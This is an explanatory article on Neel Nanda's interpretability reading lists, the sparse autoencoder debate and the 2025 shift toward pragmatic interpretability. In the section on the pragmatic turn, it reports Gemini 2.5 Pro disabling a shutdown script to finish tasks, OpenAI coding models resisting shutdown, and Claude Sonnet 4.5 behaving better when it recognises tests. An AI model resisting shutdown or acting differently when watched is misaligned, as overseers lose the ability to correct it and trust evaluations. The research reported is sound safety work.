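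An older complaint was about what the 2022 list left out. A commenter asked why AI safety researchers dismiss the large academic field of interpretability. Nanda said he was confused about this too. He suggested that rigorous mechanistic work is hard to publish because it does not fit benchmarks, and that much academic work measures whether people find an explanation helpful, which may not reflect what the network is doing. He also conceded that "it's actually great and I'm just being a chauvinist" was a coherent explanation. A second commenter noted that a survey Nanda had described as covering "the rest of interpretability" was about networks' internal structure, much like his own field. Nanda admitted he had only vaguely skimmed it. In 2024 he dropped the surveys without settling the question.

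### The eight papers on sparse autoencoders

In July 2024 Nanda considered sparse autoencoders one of the most promising tools in the field. The eight papers he listed on them were all about a year old or less. He left out the 2023 paper by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, one of the two that started this work on language models. This fits his warning that he would not always cite whoever came first.

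*Towards Monosemanticity*, from Anthropic, is the one Nanda recommends reading in full. It found interpretable features in a one-layer model. His main criticism is that features in such a model feed directly into the logits, so it is unsurprising that they are linear. Two later papers showed that the method works on far larger models. OpenAI's researchers applied it to GPT-4 with a "top-k" design, which keeps the k strongest units and sets the rest to zero. Nanda had heard that the resulting features were not very interpretable, though he had not checked properly. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and found abstract features, including one for unsafe code that also responds to pictures of browser security warnings. It also found that an autoencoder is more likely to learn a concept the more often the concept appears in the training data and the more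 working units the autoencoder has, with the probability following an S-shaped curve.

Three papers used the features to study how models compute. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Sam Marks and colleagues, built circuits out of features instead of heads and neurons. Nanda's mentees trained autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers, and used them to learn more about the IOI circuit and to work out roughly what every head in GPT-2 Small does. Another group of mentees developed transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. A transcoder is a sparse substitute for the layer, and is easier to trace than the original, where any one feature involves most of the neurons. The mentees still struggled to read circuits from the weights alone, because many features that looked connected were never active together.

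The last two papers are about improving and measuring the technique. Nanda's team at DeepMind introduced gated autoencoders, which gave similar reconstructions with half as many active features. Makelov, Lange and colleagues tested autoencoders on the IOI task, where researchers roughly know which features to expect, so they could train a set of labeled feature directions and compare the autoencoders against it. Even there, they could not rule out having missed a feature, such as the gender of the names.

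Nanda had three reservations. The field lacked good measures of an autoencoder's quality. Nobody had shown that autoencoders beat existing methods in a fair comparison on a real-world task, although he saw the start of an application in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which used features to reduce gender bias in a classifier. He also thought many people had drawn the wrong conclusion from Golden Gate Claude, a public demo in which Anthropic turned up one feature until the model talked obsessively about the Golden Gate Bridge. The demo showed that features affect behaviour, but Nanda thought simpler methods, perhaps even prompting, would steer a model just as well. He expected understanding and best practice to be substantially different "in a year or two". Later in 2024 he gave a workshop talk, *Sparse Autoencoders*, on how well the technique worked and its biggest problems.

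### Fair comparisons

The first large test of Nanda's caveat about steering supported it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making Google's Gemma 2 models include a chosen concept in their answers, using 500 concepts for each layer tested. An AI judge scored each answer on the concept, the instruction and fluency, and failing any one of these ruined the total score. Prompting did best, followed by finetuning, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Other methods also beat them at detecting concepts, and one of the best was taking the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

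Nanda's team published its own test in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful requests to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They expected that a probe using only a few autoencoder features would not rely on accidental patterns in the training data, and so would work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks (text designed to get past a model's refusals) and some with changes that made a harmful request innocuous, such as asking only for the request's word count. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and changes.

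An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means the probe ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Probes using a single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders also seemed to lose relevant information. A linear probe trained on their reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts than one trained on the original activations, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

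The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that all the questions in an early version of the training data were harmless, so a probe could succeed by detecting question marks. The team fixed this before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. Smith and colleagues decided to stop prioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders and suspected that the field had over-invested in them, though they did not call the technique useless.

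*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-wrote, reached a similar conclusion from 113 classification tasks, including versions with little data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. Autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers wrote that they were repeatedly fooled by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

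Marks thought that Smith and colleagues' experiment tested the wrong thing. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not make sparse probes generalise better, because that depends on whether a classifier should rely on only a few concepts. He thought a fairer test would let a person decide which features the classifier may use, as in his own work on gender bias. Nanda replied that this experiment was only one reason for the change, alongside other failed applications and known defects such as missing features. He also thought that if good autoencoders existed, finding uses for them should not be so hard. Marks's argument is sound for the probing experiment, but his preferred example had weakened too. The gender bias task had excited Nanda in 2024, but simply deleting gendered words also does well on it.

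Nanda's forecast came true within eight months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from his team at Google DeepMind in December 2025, describes a wider move away from ambitious reverse-engineering that included the team itself.

### The debate in 2026

Later work supports Nanda's worry about quality measures. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, the top-k type, recovered 43%. On real models, the researchers compared trained autoencoders with versions that had some parts frozen or restricted at random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90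 for the trained ones, and 0.73 for editing a model's answers, compared with 0.72.

Those scores undermine the measures, but they do not show that training achieves nothing. One of the restricted versions let training move each feature direction as long as its cosine with the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more, so training could still determine up to 36% of the direction's squared length.

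*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined the standard set of tests. Two of the measures, both based on the *Sparse Feature Circuits* work, could get worse the longer an autoencoder trained. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished four closely related designs with confidence. The most reliable test used the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues' negative result.

Defenders of autoencoders mostly claim less than people hoped for in 2024. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that autoencoders are often worse when the user already knows which concept to detect or steer. They argue that autoencoders are strong when the concept is unknown, such as when asking what makes some headlines attract more clicks. The question-mark discovery is a small example. But autoencoders also need to be compared fairly with other methods of discovery. Kantamneni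 and colleagues used simpler methods to find similar flaws in datasets, and Marks reported that searching a model's training data by meaning was a good baseline in an exercise on auditing models.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute part of the *AxBench* result. They thought poor labels made the autoencoders perform poorly, so they matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts and tuned the steering strength for each feature. Steering then worked nearly as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of finetuning, though still not as well as prompting. They kept only the 50 best feature-label matches, so a user with a particular concept in mind might not find a feature for it.

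Adrià Garriga-Alonso makes a more ambitious defence of sparse autoencoders in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. He says they did not help his own research at all. But he also says that finding a model's concepts is the only way to understand it fully, and that there is no better method yet for finding them. He considers the loss of interest an overcorrection, and attributes much of the earlier enthusiasm to Nanda's charisma and the number of young researchers Nanda was mentoring.

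## How newcomers used the guides, and how the advice changed

Nanda intended the glossary and the reading lists to be used as part of a longer program for entering the field, not as a course on their own. He described that program in several other posts, and it involved a lot of coding.

### The route in 2022

Newcomers started with a list of prerequisites that Nanda wrote with Jess Smith. Nanda and Smith thought people "wildly overestimate" the core skills they need. They asked for linear algebra, some probability and calculus, basic Python and a close understanding of the transformer. Their hardest exercise was to code and train a tiny GPT-2. Readers who met all the prerequisites could go straight to the 2022 reading list. A note on a later copy recommends Nanda's "Concrete Steps" post of December 2022 as a better starting point.

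In that post, Nanda advised spending at least a third of the time writing code. He set out four steps, most with a test of whether the reader was ready to move on:

1. Learn enough machine learning to train a small network that recognises handwritten digits.
2. Understand in detail how a transformer works.
3. Do Callum McDougall's coding tutorials for TransformerLens, and understand 80% of the solutions.
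4. Optionally, read the glossary and get a rough idea of what 80% of its sections are about.

Readers then chose between building on a paper, working on an open problem and reading widely in the field. The glossary was an optional overview at first and later a place to look up terms. The 2022 list helped readers choose a paper to build on and guided those who wanted to read widely.

Nanda's default suggestion for anyone who couldn't decide what to do was to build on a paper. He wanted them to load the model it studied, check its claims as they read, note which ones seemed most suspicious, and then try to extend the work. They needed only one good paper from the list to do this.

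For the second option, Nanda had written a series of posts with 200 open problems, and he described his talk *Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* as partly an advertisement for the series. He warned beginners to pick a problem that looked too easy, because their sense of difficulty would be badly wrong. For a weekend hackathon, Nanda's *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* shortened the route to watching a video about transformers, skimming a TransformerLens demo and picking a problem.

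Some readers later applied to MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers. By 2025 Nanda asked his applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research project about a problem they chose. General study beforehand did not count towards the limit.

### Evidence that people used them

Nanda reviewed the 2024 list about a year and a half after posting it. He estimated that the list had taken him five to ten hours, and said he had pointed many people to it. He wrote that it "direly needs an update", but thought even a year of use had justified the effort. Readers' comments are mostly friendly, and one thanked him for clearing up confusion about existing techniques. The survey by Bereska and Gavves shows that academics also knew his posts.

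Links, citations and votes are evidence of attention. They do not show that anyone learned the material.

Learners' accounts are more informative, but there are few of them. *Neel Nanda's tutorial* is a set of notes by an anonymous learner following his 2025 guide. The learner used Nanda's template to code a small transformer, but found *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* "kind of too complicated for me right now". Both reading lists give that paper top priority. Another learner's blog post, *Mechanistic Interpretability: A Practical Introduction*, recommends four steps, starting with McDougall's tutorials (now part of a course called ARENA), followed by Nanda's video walkthroughs, Anthropic's papers, and then replication. It doesn't include the glossary or the reading lists in these steps. Two accounts cannot show what most newcomers did, but in both, the coding material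 seems to have been at least as useful as the texts.

There are better figures for Nanda's mentoring. In his 2025 call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, he reported mentoring 50 junior researchers in three years and supervising more than 30 MATS papers. Seven former mentees were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies. In one group of eight, five had started with minimal experience in the field.

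These results are weak evidence about the guides, because nobody can separate the guides' effect from the other influences on Nanda's mentees. He selects mentees heavily. Under the 2025 rules, about 32 applicants would enter a five-week trial and about eight would continue to a 12-week research phase, where each pair would meet him for an hour and a half a week. Mentees could also use his software library. Nanda has said that one group was strikingly better than the group six months earlier, and he credited much of the difference to better language models for coding.

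### The September 2025 guide

In September 2025 Nanda published a new guide, *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*. He divides the work into three stages:

1. Learn the basics in at most a month, or about 200 working hours.
2. Spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each.
3. Work in sprints of one to two weeks, and after each one switch to something else unless the project is going very well.

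Nanda orders the skills by how quickly beginners get feedback on them. A beginner finds out within minutes or hours whether an experiment runs, but may need weeks to learn whether it was the right one to run, and months to learn whether an idea was any good. He therefore tells beginners to practise the fast skills first and to "cheat" on the slow ones, for example by extending a published paper. One of his starter projects uses models that another researcher has trained to keep a word secret, and the beginner tries as many methods as possible to find the word.

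Nanda's advice gives reading a smaller place than it did in 2022, when a literature review was one of the three options. He now calls it a common mistake to spend months on papers before writing code. He still links to the 2024 list, but wants readers to skim the summaries, explore a few papers and read at least one carefully. A recent graduate commented on the guide that they kept finding articles that recommended a different plan, and got less done than by simply trying something.

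In this version, Nanda relies on language models for much of the teaching. He advises learners to paste a paper into a model's context, explain it in their own words and ask for criticism. Because models tend to flatter the user, he suggests telling the model that someone else wrote the explanation. He also recommends giving one model's answer to another to check. But he tells learners not to copy code from a model while doing the tutorials, since the aim is to learn rather than just finish the exercises. He expected this part of the guide to become outdated quickly, and newer models have since replaced the ones he named.

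A language model can serve some of the glossary's purposes, since it can define a term at whatever length the reader wants and answer follow-up questions. For an overview of techniques, Nanda recommends an academic survey by Javier Ferrando and colleagues, which he suggests pasting into a model as well.

### New essentials

Nanda lists four techniques that every newcomer should be able to code on a simple model such as GPT-2 Small: activation patching, linear probes, sparse autoencoders and maximum activating examples. Using maximum activating examples means finding the texts that most strongly activate a neuron or feature and reading them to see what they have in common.

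Activation patching was already one of Nanda's two favourite techniques in the glossary. The other, direct logit attribution, is now only "nice-to-have". Sparse autoencoders are now essential, though newcomers need to know only how to use one, not how to train one. Nanda's advice has changed most on linear probes, which the glossary listed under "Non-MI Techniques" and which he now places at the core of the field.

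Nanda promotes probes because they work. They take little compute and are a competitive way to monitor a deployed model, for instance to detect users who are trying to make biological weapons. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes" and described them as simple and boring. In the guide, he finds it "kind of embarrassing" that such an old technique has proved so useful.

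He also sets an exercise on steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. The learner collects activations from 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones and takes the difference of the two averages:

v = average(happy) − average(sad)

The learner then adds a multiple of v to the residual stream x while the model writes:

x' = x + c v

Another language model rates how happy the text seems. Nanda warns that the result depends heavily on c, so learners should try several values. The exercise needs only averages and addition, but it covers collecting activations, intervening on a model and measuring the effect.

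His definition of the field has also broadened beyond reverse-engineering. In 2025 Nanda counts any attempt to understand a model through its internals as mechanistic interpretability. His team later set this out as a grid:

| | To understand the model | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Using weights and activations | Mechanistic interpretability | Model internals, such as steering |
| Using only inputs and outputs | Black-box interpretability, such as reading a model's written reasoning | Standard machine learning |

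A reader asked whether "mechanistic" still required a causal explanation. Nanda replied that the meaning had drifted, and that he now treats whether work uses a model's internals and whether it is rigorous as separate questions.

He also warns newcomers about three past or fading fads: toy models trained on algorithmic tasks (including his own grokking work), finding circuits like the IOI circuit, and small improvements to sparse autoencoders. He complains that after researchers found a circuit, there was usually no obvious next step. The heads and layers in it often had no single clear meaning, so the circuit rarely led to deeper insight.

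### The pragmatic turn

By then Nanda had given up on complete reverse-engineering, which he called "basically doomed". He thinks models have some understandable high-level structure and very many minor rules of thumb that nobody will fully work out. On 1 December 2025 he and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which turned this view into advice for other researchers. They recommend choosing a goal that matters for safety, finding a task on today's models that measures progress towards it, and trying the simplest methods first.

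In one of their examples, Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers built a vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind's researchers point out that subtracting such a vector could in principle cause bad behaviour instead of uncovering it, though they doubt it did here.

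In their other main example, which they studied without looking at the model's internals, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. The team read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction, so the explanation may not cover every model.

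In 2022 Nanda told beginners to start with small models, and much of the glossary is about GPT-2 Small. His team now considers toy models and GPT-2 Small too different from current systems for open-ended exploration, because researchers may end up studying quirks that exist nowhere else. Small models remain suitable for practising techniques.

### Replies from the ambitious side

Four days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended full reverse-engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compared current methods to debugging a program by printing values, and real understanding to using a debugger. He argued that future AI will probably differ a lot from current models, and that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning.

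Gao's evidence was a method that trains models with very few connections. In these models, around half a dozen neurons and attention channels are enough to explain a behaviour about as complex as the IOI task, whereas the IOI circuit's 26 heads have 1,664 channels in total (64 each). The two numbers are not directly comparable, because Gao's team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the IOI researchers studied an existing one. Gao acknowledged this difference and guessed that the method could be extended to existing models.

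The two sides disagree most about how to measure progress. Gao wants stricter tests of explanations, such as replacing a model's activations with ones predicted from the explanation and checking that performance holds up. He admits that every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests. Nanda's team would judge ambitious work by what it achieves on practical tasks. One commenter asked Gao what "full understanding" could mean, since no person can hold all of a model's detail in mind. Another replied that if developers train against the signals that pragmatic tools detect, models may learn to hide them, and that deeper understanding might be more robust to this.

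*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a related worry, that practical tests select the wrong work. It argues that interpretability methods carry extra overhead but must still beat simpler baselines, so the field keeps whatever scores best on the metric, even if it explains little. Nanda's team partly answered this in advance. Their tasks can test understanding directly, for example by asking researchers to find a goal that someone has deliberately trained into a model. They also conceded that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and that some of the field should keep doing it.

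### What 2026 changed

Anthropic's interpretability team, whose papers feature prominently in both lists, has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a shift from fully decomposing models towards research that could help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This weakens the 2025 advice to begin by reading what a model writes, and makes learning to work with activations more worthwhile.

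Other researchers have questioned whether neurons are as hard to interpret as the case for sparse autoencoders assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition, and that most neurons are understandable, even in very large models. He re-examined InceptionV1, an early image model with almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Ordinary architectural improvements made 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for language models in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomed both works but cautioned that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods apply to those companies' unpublished architectures.

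In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to interpret neurons directly, but it does not refute superposition, which also requires such overlaps to be rare. For newcomers, it means that neurons are an active research subject again. The 2024 list is a poor guide to this debate because it dropped most of the work on image models.

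### One person's taste

Nanda wrote much of the introductory reading, built a widely used tool, mentored dozens of researchers and ran a team at a major company, so a mistake in his judgement could affect many people's first projects. For example, he promoted sparse autoencoders in the 2024 list, and 14 months later he counted some of his own papers on them as part of a fad. He also tells MATS applicants that he will be more excited by projects that match his interests, so his influence extends beyond what newcomers read.

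The concern is older than these guides and extends beyond Nanda. Commenting on Google DeepMind's statement, a long-standing critic of the field thanked Nanda for changing course publicly when "most people pivot quietly". The critic also thought the community should reflect on its "genius worship culture", meaning its attitude to Chris Olah.

Nanda defends opinionated guides on the grounds that many papers are not worth reading, so an experienced researcher's judgement often helps a beginner more than a neutral survey does. He also thinks more researchers should write such guides, because they take so little time. Having more of them would be the best answer to the objection, since a beginner could then compare several people's opinions. In the 2025 guide he calls his recommendations "nudges", says he may be wrong, and expects that at least one paper he co-wrote in the previous year or two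 is substantially false.

For other perspectives, Nanda recommends *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by more than two dozen researchers. He warns that they are opinionated and often disagree, and tells readers not to defer to the review too much. It covers a wider range of views than his own lists, but it is not fully independent of him, because its authors include Nanda himself and Arthur Conmy, a former mentee who now works for him.
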